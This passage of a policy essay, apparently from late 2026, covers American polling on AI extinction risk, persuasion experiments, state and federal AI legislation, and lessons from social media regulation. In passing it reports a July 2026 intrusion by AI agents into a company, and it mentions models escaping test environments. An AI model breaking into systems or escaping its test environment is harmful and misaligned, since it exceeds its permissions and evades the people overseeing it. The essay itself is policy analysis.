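|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Yahoo/YouGov, late 2025 | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| ABC News, October 2026 | High risk of human extinction | 33% |
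| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Likely that humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico, September 2026 | Almost certain | 17% |

The share of people who agree falls as the answer commits them to a stronger claim. "Could potentially threaten" is easy to accept because a possible threat is hard to rule out. "Concerned" is ambiguous, since one person might use it to mean that disaster is probable, while another might think disaster very unlikely but be concerned because so much is at stake. The second person's reasoning is in line with the expected-harm calculation, so concern is in some ways a better measure of whether people take severity into account. But the answer doesn't show which of these a person means, and polls give no good evidence on how much weight people put on severity alone.

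Some people also tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them, and one result suggests that this affects answers about extinction. YouGov's 2023 survey asked how likely each of nine things was to wipe out humanity, and 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to do so. That placed it near the bottom of the list, well behind nuclear weapons at 70%. But 25% said the same of an alien invasion. It's hard to believe that a quarter of Americans seriously expect aliens to kill everyone, so a fair number of people probably answer "somewhat likely" when they mean only that they can imagine it. If so, some of the 44% must have meant only that about AI.

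People readily agree to poll questions that involve no trade-off. Quinnipiac's question about safety standards mentioned slower development, but 77% of the same respondents wanted companies to slow down or stop, so most had no reason to see that as a drawback. Support for a pause was 48% when Politico offered continued development for its potential benefits as the alternative. Reuters/Ipsos made people choose between ensuring that AI is developed safely and responsibly (73%) and staying ahead of the rest of the world (23%). That is a real trade-off, but the loss would fall on the country, not on the person answering. None of these polls asked whether people would accept a more expensive service or a smaller pension for safer AI.

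Open questions, by contrast, can understate concern about extinction. Some of the voters who told Fox News only that AI was "dangerous" may have had extinction in mind. Answers to an open question can show that extinction isn't the first thing most people think of, without showing that they would dismiss it if somebody raised it.

### Belief without priority

The Argument's poll is the most useful evidence on how the public prioritizes AI risk, because it asked the same 3,008 voters about both the likelihood of extinction from AI and their two most important issues. While 27% thought extinction was likely, only 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not list AI, which means that more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely considered at least two other issues more important.

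If those voters meant what they said, they were underrating the risk by their own standards, because likely extinction should matter more to almost anyone than inflation does. But the answers about aliens suggest that they may not have meant it. People can answer a poll from a vague sense that AI is frightening, without having drawn any conclusions from it.

There are also more sensible reasons for leaving AI off the list. A voter may think no candidate would handle it better than another, and AP-NORC found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage on AI. Others feel powerless over AI, which gives them some reason to vote on health care instead. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver, told AP, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

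Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. Jain compares it to abortion. Overturning Roe v. Wade was unpopular beforehand, but polls didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until it happened. He also cautions that nobody can yet know the political effect of AI. Yank-Jacobs fears that only a crisis would make the issue matter more to voters. The events of the summer were a small crisis, but by October AI was still well behind the economy and health care among the issues people considered important to their vote. No pollster seems to have repeated The Argument's question, though, so we can't tell whether its 6% had grown.

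In July 2023, 70% of voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They could agree without ranking anything else lower, whereas The Argument's question let respondents choose only two items. The 6% is probably more informative than the 70% for a legislator deciding how to use limited time.

### Experiments on what changes people's minds

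Polls record what people think at one moment. To test whether talk of extinction changes their views, researchers have shown people different material and compared their answers.

Many researchers who study present harms worry that stories about extinction draw attention away from discrimination, fakes and lost jobs. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments, more than 10,000 people in total read headlines about AI that described catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but not less concerned about immediate harms. People were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

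These experiments are good evidence that individuals don't have a fixed stock of worry about AI. But newspapers have limited front pages and legislatures have limited sitting days, so catastrophe might still crowd out other subjects there, even if readers can worry about both. The experiments also measured people's answers soon after a brief exposure, and those answers may not last.

In a study of 1,063 people, Trippenbach and colleagues tested which arguments about AI are most persuasive. Messages about extinction performed worst, and messages about jobs and children performed best. The researchers work for advocacy groups, which is a reason for some caution, but a group that campaigns on AI has little to gain from misjudging which of its messages work.

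The two studies are compatible. Headlines about catastrophe can make people more concerned about it and still be a poor way to win them over, perhaps because the claim sounds far-fetched or leaves them feeling that nothing can be done. Campaigners who read the message test would have good reason to talk about children instead of extinction, and legislators would then hear more about children.

Longer exposure may have more effect than a headline. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a public talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, answered questions and counterarguments from the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes, and took questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after, and 89 of the about 180 attendees completed both surveys.

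In the surveys, respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares calculated the average from the midpoints of those ranges, and it rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 respondents, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

The talk had the most effect on newcomers. Among the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject before, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised it and 2 lowered it, but this group is too small to support a conclusion. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

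An audience that puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% is very different from the general public. These people had chosen to attend an evening talk with an alarming title, and half of them did not complete both surveys. There was no comparison group, and people who have just heard a speaker argue for something may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous survey. Soares also both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. The result shows that an hour of argument can raise some people's estimates a little, but not what it would do for an audience that had not come to hear it, or whether anyone still felt the same way a month later.

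### What the September polls do to the claim that extinction doesn't move people

In the polls of September 2026, 73% of respondents were concerned about human survival and 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. A campaigner could reasonably have concluded from the earlier message test that extinction doesn't move people, but as a claim about belief, that now looks wrong. It was already doubtful, since 46% of Americans were concerned about extinction in April 2023, and Hoes and Gilardi had shown that a few headlines could make people more concerned about catastrophe.

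But the message test measured persuasion, which the polls don't. A message can fail to persuade because most people already accept it. The polls also don't show which argument would win more support for a law or bring more people to a meeting, so they don't contradict the test's result on that narrower question.

The result may be out of date. By late September, people had heard about real AI agents breaking into a real company, and the heads of several leading developers had called for a slower pace. Only 26% of Politico's respondents thought such leaders were warning about extinction as a marketing stunt. People who once would have dismissed the warning as science fiction might now find it believable. But their fear could also fade as news coverage declines. Politico's poll began the day after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slowdown, so it measured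 opinion at an unusual moment. ABC's poll a month later found extinction at the bottom of its list, although its question was stricter.

Repeating the message test with a new sample would be the direct way to find out. If the extinction message still ranked last, campaigners would have reason to keep talking about jobs and children, even to people who privately expect something much worse.

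## How public anger becomes law

A complaint turns into law most easily when people can see a victim and blame a particular company or person, and when the press covers the case. It also helps if a legislature already has power over the matter, if someone can draft a remedy quickly, and if the opponents are weak or divided. Catastrophic risk does badly on most of these counts.

### From a harm to a statute

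Chatbot laws went through every step. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a survey of state AI laws for the Institute for Family Studies, connects the push for them with lawsuits over the deaths of two teenagers. Sewell Setzer III was 14 and Adam Raine was 16 when they died by suicide, and their families blamed chatbots made by Character.AI and OpenAI. States already regulate consumer products, so none had to wait for Congress. The remedy was also easy to write into law. A chatbot must tell users that it isn't human, and its operator must have a plan for users who mention self-harm. California and New York passed laws of this kind in 2025. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts 14 more in the first half of 2026, from eight states under Republican control and six under Democratic control.

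An AI catastrophe hasn't happened yet, so no victims' parents can testify about one. Most Americans had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown, so press coverage isn't the obstacle. California could sue OpenAI over the July 2026 intrusion because the state knew whose agents were involved. Blame for a future catastrophe is harder to assign because nobody knows which company's model would cause it, and competition between developers, one of the main drivers of the risk, isn't any single developer's fault.

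States can set rules for companies that do business within their borders, but a dangerous model would threaten people everywhere. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, wants states to keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud while the federal government handles catastrophic risks. That division would be sensible if Congress acted, but Fiefia wasn't confident that it could pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months. Meanwhile, he plans to bring back a state bill he withdrew earlier in 2026, which would have made AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents.

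Safety requirements are also harder to draft. A legislature can ban fake nudes by extending an older law on intimate images, but a law requiring models to be safe has to define "safe". On the same panel as Fiefia, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, said that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure. CCIA's members have lobbyists, unlike the people who post fake nudes, and may benefit from delay, but lawmakers would need that definition anyway.

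Laws tend to follow these steps, but some skip them. California and New York both enacted laws on frontier developers in 2025 without a death or injury to cite. *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the federal campaign to block state AI laws helped start New York's effort, the RAISE Act. The dispute with the federal government apparently supplied some of the political pressure that usually comes from harm to victims.

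### Four theories of attention

The economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). For years only specialists care about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people assume that someone can fix the problem quickly. They lose interest as they learn what a solution would cost, and their attention moves to another problem. Downs expected this cycle mainly for problems that hurt a minority and stem from arrangements that benefit most people or a powerful few.

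Concern about extinction partly fits Downs's "issue-attention cycle", in which public interest in a problem surges and then fades. It faded after 2023 and then revived, but Downs allowed for revivals, which makes his theory hard to refute. Anger about data centres fits less well and may outlast the usual cycle, because electricity bills reach almost everyone every month. Downs also noticed that programmes created at the height of public interest tend to survive its decline, so even a modest reporting law passed at that point may be more valuable than it seems.

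Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) is about "focusing events", which are sudden, rare events that do harm or reveal that greater harm is possible, and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. Congress had argued about oil-spill liability for more than a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in March 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later. Birkland found that such events change policy more when organised groups have proposals ready. Scientists and engineers pressed for better earthquake policy, but no comparable group did so for hurricanes, which changed policy less.

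The July intrusion meets much of this definition, because it was sudden and suggested that worse could follow. Campaigners and legislators also already had proposals ready. But the damage was small and no individual suffered visibly. OpenAI also published its findings almost six weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, whereas pictures of dead seabirds from an oil spill appear on television the same week.

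In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein start from the finding that people judge a risk by how easily examples come to mind. Each person who voices a fear makes it more familiar to others, and some people go along because expressing doubt would look callous. Activists can start or steer this process, which the paper calls an availability cascade. Its best-known example is Love Canal, a chemical dump in New York State. Public alarm about the dump led to the federal Superfund law of 1980, although Kuran and Sunstein considered the evidence of harm to residents' health weak. They worried that cascades produce expensive laws against small risks while larger ones are neglected.

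Chatbot laws have spread about as fast as this theory predicts. Laws against a serious danger could spread just as quickly, so the speed doesn't show that legislators exaggerated the danger. The theory could also help explain why fear of extinction grew among liberals but not conservatives, if people were taking cues from their own side.

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) covers the opposite case, in which hardly anyone is paying attention. Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Managers generally got the rules they wanted because voters didn't care about the subject and politicians deferred to the managers' expertise. Those advantages shrink when voters start to care about an issue.

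AI legislation supports this theory fairly well. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, and he signed it anyway. In Texas, by contrast, legislators removed many of the private-sector duties from a much-discussed AI bill before passing it in 2025. Illinois is harder for the theory to explain, because it passed a law requiring independent audits of some large frontier developers even though few voters anywhere name frontier models as their concern.

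Culpepper's argument probably matters most after a law has passed. Voters may demand audits, but few will follow the debate over what auditors should measure, so companies can expect to get much of what they want from it.

### What legislatures have passed

CCIA's chief economist counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Other counts of the year's new laws range from roughly 100 (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026, *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing*) to 219 (Consumer Federation of America, 2025). All could be correct, because no two groups define an AI law the same way. For example, some include driverless cars, but Hayden does not.

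MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, has the most useful breakdown because it records whom each law binds. Its *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 1,208 bills and 144 laws. The last column below places each group on the chain from chips to an injured person. These placements are rough because some laws act at more than one point.

| Subject | Laws enacted in 2025 | Where they act |
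|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 67 | Output and harm |
| Government's own use of AI | 22 | Use |
| Frontier developers | 2 | Internal deployment and release |
| Other duties on private companies | 26 | Mostly use and output |
| No duties, such as study groups | 27 | None |

Frontier laws made up just over 1% of the total, but that share doesn't measure their effect. Two laws that bind the biggest developers could affect catastrophic risk more than 67 that mostly punish individuals.

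An earlier MultiState report, *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), describes 26 laws that impose duties on the private sector, most of them very narrow. A Nevada law stops public utilities from letting AI make the final decision to cut off service in an emergency. A California law requires food delivery platforms to give customers a way to reach a human. California's frontier law is the only one of the 26 that addresses a developer's internal use of its own models. New York's frontier law came too late in the year to be included.

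Proposed bills also rarely focused on frontier models. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) classified 2.9% of the bills that could affect private companies under frontier or foundation models. Much of the filtering therefore happens before anyone votes.

Chatbots accounted for only 3.8% of the same bills and began the period about as obscure as frontier models. By July 2026, state legislators had introduced more than 100 companion-chatbot bills and enacted 14. On frontier models, they had enacted one narrow provision, Connecticut's protection for whistleblowers at developers, and the Illinois audit bill was waiting for a signature. One likely reason the two subjects diverged within a year is the teenagers' deaths. Another is that the federal government had told states which subjects it would leave alone.

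Brennen counts 109 AI laws and 28 data-centre laws passed in the first half of 2026. The data-centre laws affect inputs to AI, and many give states more control over building and power costs. Most data-centre laws passed in 2025 extended tax breaks instead. At least six of the 2026 AI laws restrict how health insurers use AI. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up* (2026) finds that most state AI laws impose duties on businesses that use AI, not only on those that build it.

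Some of this legislation is unrelated to public anger. Of the 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025 that Hayden examined, 43 were budget measures, often for AI research or education, and 20 promoted economic development. West Virginia even exempted data centres from local zoning rules. Using the total number of AI laws to measure the backlash therefore overstates it.

### What the preemption proposals spare

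In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to preempt state AI laws, meaning override them with federal law, by attaching a ten-year moratorium on such laws to a budget bill. A late compromise would have shortened it to five years and exempted laws on subjects such as children's online safety, provided they did not burden AI too heavily. The compromise fell apart, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

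President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. The text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has two of his advisers draft a law for Congress that would preempt state AI laws in conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Their draft may not touch state laws on three subjects:

- child safety
- AI compute and data-centre infrastructure, except for generally applicable permitting reforms
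- a state government's own purchase and use of AI

The order leaves room for other exemptions but doesn't name frontier developers. It also targets the publication and reporting requirements that frontier laws rely on. The commerce secretary must look for state laws that compel disclosure in ways that might violate the Constitution, and the Federal Communications Commission must consider a federal reporting standard that would override conflicting state ones.

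The exemptions for the listed subjects limit only what the advisers may propose to Congress. They do not apply to the sections of the order that create a Justice Department task force to sue states and make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. The task force could in principle still sue a state over a chatbot law.

The White House published the resulting framework on 20 March 2026. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) explains that it is a set of nonbinding recommendations, which combine child protection with "targeted" preemption and a warning against open-ended liability. DLA Piper's *White House releases the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists scams and higher energy rates among the framework's other concerns. Children, scams and power bills are all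 things Americans complain about in polls. On data centres, the framework tries to combine the competing aims of faster construction and protection from the cost.

No federal statute has overridden a state AI law, and an executive order can't do so alone, but pressure may still lead states to weaken their own laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes how Colorado replaced its 2024 law on AI discrimination with a weaker one based on giving people notice, after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued but before any court ruled.

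Brennen thinks the order may have influenced what states chose to regulate. By July 2026, 29 states had enacted AI laws, down from 39 at the same point in 2025, but the number of laws had fallen only from 121 to 109. Lawmaking shifted towards child safety, data centres and consumer protection. But he says children and data centres would probably have attracted attention anyway. He also found no simple pattern by party or broadband funding in which states held back. It is plausible but unproven that the exemptions steered legislators.

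If they did, the effect on catastrophic risk would be perverse, because states would have the most freedom on subjects that already anger voters and the least on frontier developers, where Congress has passed nothing to replace state rules. The original version of the leading House bill on frontier developers would have blocked some new state rules, though one of its sponsors is rewriting that part.

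### How a grievance could reach the frontier

Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) offered a more hopeful view. It argued that the public calls for intervention as a new technology's problems accumulate, and that policymakers usually respond. Complaints may also merge. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told the panel with Fiefia and Schruers that voters increasingly see AI, surveillance and data centres as connected. His group campaigns for stronger rules, so he would welcome that. If he is right, a politician could win votes by promising control over AI in general, and a frontier law would be one way to keep that promise.

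Child-safety laws have already begun to intervene earlier in the chain from development to harm. California's first chatbot law dealt mainly with warnings and with what a chatbot says. In September 2026 the state went further, requiring developers to assess the risks their chatbots pose to children and to submit to independent audits, according to Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026). Illinois also chose audits, in its case for frontier developers. A legislature that has drafted one audit law will find the next one easier to draft, even though an audit of whether a chatbot flatters teenagers doesn't check whether a model can escape a test environment.

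The July intrusion has also had some effect. Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that a few states have filed or are considering actions over intrusions by AI agents, generally under broad consumer protection laws. In November, New York's attorney general announced a unit that will enforce both the state's frontier law and its chatbot law. That month, more than two dozen members of the House of Representatives formed an AI safety caucus. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says the caucus will examine what went wrong when AI systems malfunction and inform Congress's response.

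But the laws that governors signed that autumn were mostly not about existential risk. The Associated Press notes that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a chatbot bill in late October "amid growing warnings about the existential risks" of AI. The bill bans chatbots from flattering children or encouraging them to keep secrets. It may well be a good law, but it doesn't address those risks.

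Timing explains part of this. Most state legislatures had finished their sessions by July, so they had little chance to respond to the intrusion before 2027. If Congress took as long as it did after the Exxon Valdez spill, it would pass a law in December 2027.

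## What public anger at social media regulated

Social media offers some evidence of what kind of regulation public anger at a technology leads to. In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had collected Facebook users' data to target advertisements around the 2016 US election. People were also angry about false news and foreign propaganda in that campaign, and many conservatives thought platforms were censoring them. In 2021 a former employee leaked Facebook's internal research on teenagers, and children's mental health became the main complaint.

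Some early proposals would have changed how the companies made money. Members of Congress drafted general privacy laws, and several politicians wanted to break up Facebook. But by 2025 Congress hadn't passed a general privacy law, and in November of that year a federal judge ruled that the government had failed to prove that Meta, Facebook's owner, held a monopoly. Most of the rules that became binding in the United States protect children.

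### Australia's age limit

Australia has gone further than most countries in regulating social media. Since 10 December 2025, platforms such as TikTok, Instagram and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Children and parents face no penalty. CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges* traces the rule to Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, who acted at his wife's urging and expected most parents to support him. Supporters include Wayne Holdsworth, whose teenage son took his own life after a criminal he met online shared an intimate photo of him.

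The early results are weak. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, surveyed children aged 10 to 15 around the time the rule began and again in March and April 2026. The share with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1% of the 803 children in the second survey, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026). But the share who used the platforms at all, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%, according to Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia’s Social Media Ban*. Some of the remaining use is legal, because the rule covers accounts, not watching videos while logged out.

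Khaama Press also describes a study in the medical journal The BMJ, in which researchers at the University of Newcastle followed 408 people aged 12 to 17. Three months after the rule took effect, more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts. The researchers found insufficient evidence of any substantial early effect.

Children have evaded the rule, usually by simple means. *Il fallimento del divieto social per gli under 16* (2026), a second-hand summary of the BMJ study on Beppe Grillo's political blog, reports that about 15% of children aged 12 and 13 and 19% of those aged 14 and 15 had used a fake account. Only about 3% had used a VPN, software that can make a user appear to be in another country. In eSafety's survey, about half of the children who kept an account said the platform had never asked them to verify their age. So far,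 the companies' weak checks seem to explain more of the result than the children's ingenuity.

Platforms reported that they had removed or restricted 4.7 million accounts in just over a month. That figure is a poor measure of how many children left, since one child can have several accounts and open another after losing the first. eSafety also found that parents knew less about their children's social media use after the rule began, and that children used messaging apps more.

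Malinauskas never expected full compliance, and he argues that children still use social media less than they would without a common standard. The reduction may grow as enforcement improves. In September 2026 Australia's parliament doubled the maximum penalty to A$99 million and gave eSafety more power to demand documents from companies, according to Biometric Update's *Australia expands eSafety powers, doubles penalties in platform accountability push* (2026). The regulator plans to follow more than 4,000 children and families over two years, which may show that the first three months were unrepresentative. Opponents have challenged the rule in Australia's High Court, which set hearings for November.

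Thorbecke writes in *Banning kids from social media is only half a solution* that more than two dozen countries are trying to copy Australia's ban. The United Kingdom has announced plans for a similar rule, but France's top court blocked a ban for children under 15. Such bans restrict who may have an account but don't change how a platform chooses what to show, so a 14-year-old who gets past the age check sees the same feed as before.

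### Why American law started with children

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. A parent whose child saw a harmful video could therefore sue the person who made it but usually not the platform that recommended it.

The First Amendment, which protects free speech, limits what legislators can do about the recommendations themselves. In 2024, in a case about Florida and Texas laws on how platforms moderate posts, the Supreme Court ruled that a platform's choices about what to include in a feed are protected expression. It left open whether the same protection covers a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. Courts give governments somewhat more room to restrict what children see than what adults see, so legislators have a legal as well as a political reason to write laws about children.

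Even laws about children have been hard to defend in court. In 2022 California passed a design code that would have made companies assess how a product might harm children before launching it. NetChoice, a trade group, sued, and a judge blocked the code before it took effect. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the block on the assessments because they would have made companies give opinions about which content might harm children.

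California tried again in 2024 with a bill that targeted the feed directly. Its main rules would require a parent's consent before a platform showed a minor an algorithmic feed and limit the hours for notifications (He, 2024, *California attorney general seeks to help parents shield kids from social media*). The bill became law, but in 2025 the Ninth Circuit blocked a provision on "like" counts, ruling that California had less restrictive ways to protect minors' mental health. The court did not block the limits on feeds, holding that companies would have to challenge those individually. Meta did so in November with its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025).

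The main proposal in Congress is the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). The Senate's version would let children and parents turn off infinite scroll and autoplay and opt out of algorithmic recommendations, according to Connecticut Public's *After settlement, CT mom pushes Congress to take up online safety* (2026). It would also impose a duty of care, requiring platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms to minors, such as eating disorders and compulsive use. An earlier version received 91 votes in the Senate in 2024 but stalled in the House.

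The two chambers now disagree about the duty of care. The House passed its own package by 267 to 117 in June 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). It replaced the duty with a requirement that platforms have reasonable policies and procedures, which would be easier to satisfy on paper. On 30 September, Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to pass the Senate bill without a full vote. Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open* reports that 45 attorneys general urged Congress on 3 November to pass the Senate version. KOSA was still not law then, and if it doesn't pass by the end of the year, it has to start again in the new Congress.

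Companies have lobbied heavily. CBS News' *Fears about kids' online safety unite Democrats and Republicans* reports that Meta spent $10 million on television advertisements for its teen accounts and reportedly gave about as much to a nonprofit aligned with President Trump. Meta says it prefers a law that lets parents approve the apps their teenagers download, which would put much of the work on app stores and families. Industry opposition to KOSA isn't unanimous, since Apple supports the bill. The American Civil Liberties Union also opposes it because it fears that platforms would remove lawful speech to avoid liability.

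Child protection has survived this opposition because it appeals to people who agree on little else. CBS News counted at least 35 candidates in the 2026 Senate races who had sponsored bills to curb social media, opened investigations or publicly attacked the companies over harm to young people. In Texas, both the Democrat James Talarico and the Republican Ken Paxton campaigned on the issue. Parents who have lost a child are also unusually effective advocates. Tammy Rodriguez, whose 11-year-old daughter died in 2021, belongs to a group of parents from across the political spectrum who have pressed Congress to pass KOSA.

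### The trials of 2026

Lawyers found a way around Section 230 by suing over the platforms' design instead of users' posts. The Straits Times' *Why social media giants are on trial in the US* (2026) explains that individual users have relied on product liability, the area of law behind earlier suits over cigarettes and asbestos. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in how they designed and ran their platforms, and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict.

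The companies have avoided a verdict in each of the later Los Angeles test cases. Some plaintiffs settled, and one dropped the remaining claims against Meta. In the most recent case, Snap, the maker of Snapchat, settled with two teenagers on 2 November, two days before opening statements. The terms are confidential (Bansal, 2026, *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*). Settling early also keeps executives off the witness stand and internal documents out of the news, so the public learns less about how the products work.

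States have won more than individuals. In March, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading young people about safety, and a judge later raised the total to $942 million and limited minors to 90 hours of use a month. A larger case, in which 29 states sought up to $1.4 trillion, went to trial in California on 18 August. Eight days later, Meta settled with nearly every state for up to about $17 billion over ten years, without admitting wrongdoing.

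Under the settlement, teenagers on Instagram and Facebook will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). Meta must also hide "like" counts from users under 18, silence notifications during school hours and offer a feed that doesn't use personal data to choose posts. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding.

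Kosseff (2026), in *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal*, objects that the states obtained restrictions they could not lawfully have imposed. Hiding "like" counts is the clearest example, because the Ninth Circuit had blocked a similar rule in California's law. Meta agreed to the terms, but Kosseff doubts that a company facing a possible $1.4 trillion penalty did so freely, and its users never agreed. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, sees an achievement instead, describing the deal as a quick route to a framework that lawmakers had long wanted "but could not require". Both accounts imply that litigation restricted design features that legislation had not.

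The Cambridge Analytica complaint also reached a judgment, about a decade after the election that prompted it. On 21 October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. A jury had found more than 43 million violations of the state's consumer protection laws, according to Mediafax's *Amendă record*. The judge said the violations concerned core business practices, but the offence was misleading people about how Facebook handled their data and harmful content. A company could keep collecting the same data without committing that offence if it described the collection accurately. Meta has said it will appeal.

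### How far the rules reached the product

Public anger led to the regulation of design as well as access and content. The trials were about design, and Europe had brought design under public law several years earlier.

The European Union adopted the Digital Services Act in 2022. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" their services create, including risks to minors, elections and mental health. The assessment must cover their recommendation systems. Platforms must repeat it every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must then reduce the risks they find and pay for an independent audit. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

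The European Commission has been slower to enforce the Act against the design of feeds. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, a poor public record of advertisements and a failure to give researchers data. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the Act, citing infinite scroll, autoplay and personalised recommendations. A final decision confirming this would be strong evidence that a general duty to assess risk can change the underlying product. The preliminary finding is weaker evidence, because TikTok can still contest it or offer changes.

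The main measures affect personalised feeds and data collection differently.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Personalised feeds | Data about users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's under-16 rule | In force, under challenge | No change for account holders | Age checks can require more |
| California's 2024 law | Partly blocked, feed limits under challenge | Minors need a parent's consent | Platforms need to know who is a minor |
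| Senate version of KOSA | Not passed | Minors could opt out | No new collection required |
| Digital Services Act | In force | All users can opt out on the largest platforms | No use of minors' profiles to target advertisements |
| Meta's settlement | Binding on Meta, mostly for ten years | Users under 18 can opt out | Age checks require more |

Apart from California's law, these measures leave the personalised feed as the default. This matters because few users change their settings, as Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University points out in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026). She adds that users tend to dislike chronological feeds, the alternative Meta will offer. The settlement also leaves infinite scroll in place, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). These measures do almost nothing for adults outside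 Europe.

Rules meant to protect children can increase data collection. The digital rights group EFF (2026) complains that the settlement requires Meta to collect, analyse and keep more information about teenagers. Meta also has to estimate the ages of its adult users to identify the teenagers. Public anger about surveillance and children's safety has therefore led to conflicting rules.

None of the measures in the table reduces the companies' market power. Congress did pass a law in 2024 banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law. Lawmakers could thus regulate ownership despite the First Amendment when they had a national security argument, but a new owner can run the same kind of feed.

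The settlement money is unlikely to change Meta's business by itself. The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) gives Meta's 2025 revenue as $201 billion, so $17 billion over ten years is less than 1% of revenue a year. The time limits could cost Meta more, since its revenue depends on attention, but probably not much if parents lift them. On balance, the opposing reading is right that the law reached product design, but it did so late, mostly for minors, and mostly by adding limits and options around a system that still ranks posts to keep people engaged.

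### Where the comparison with AI holds

AI resembles social media in the ways that matter most for getting a law passed. A few large companies dominate both industries, people adopted both products quickly, and grieving parents have become prominent advocates on both subjects. Judging by social media, the first strict product rules for AI will likely protect children, as the chatbot laws already suggest.

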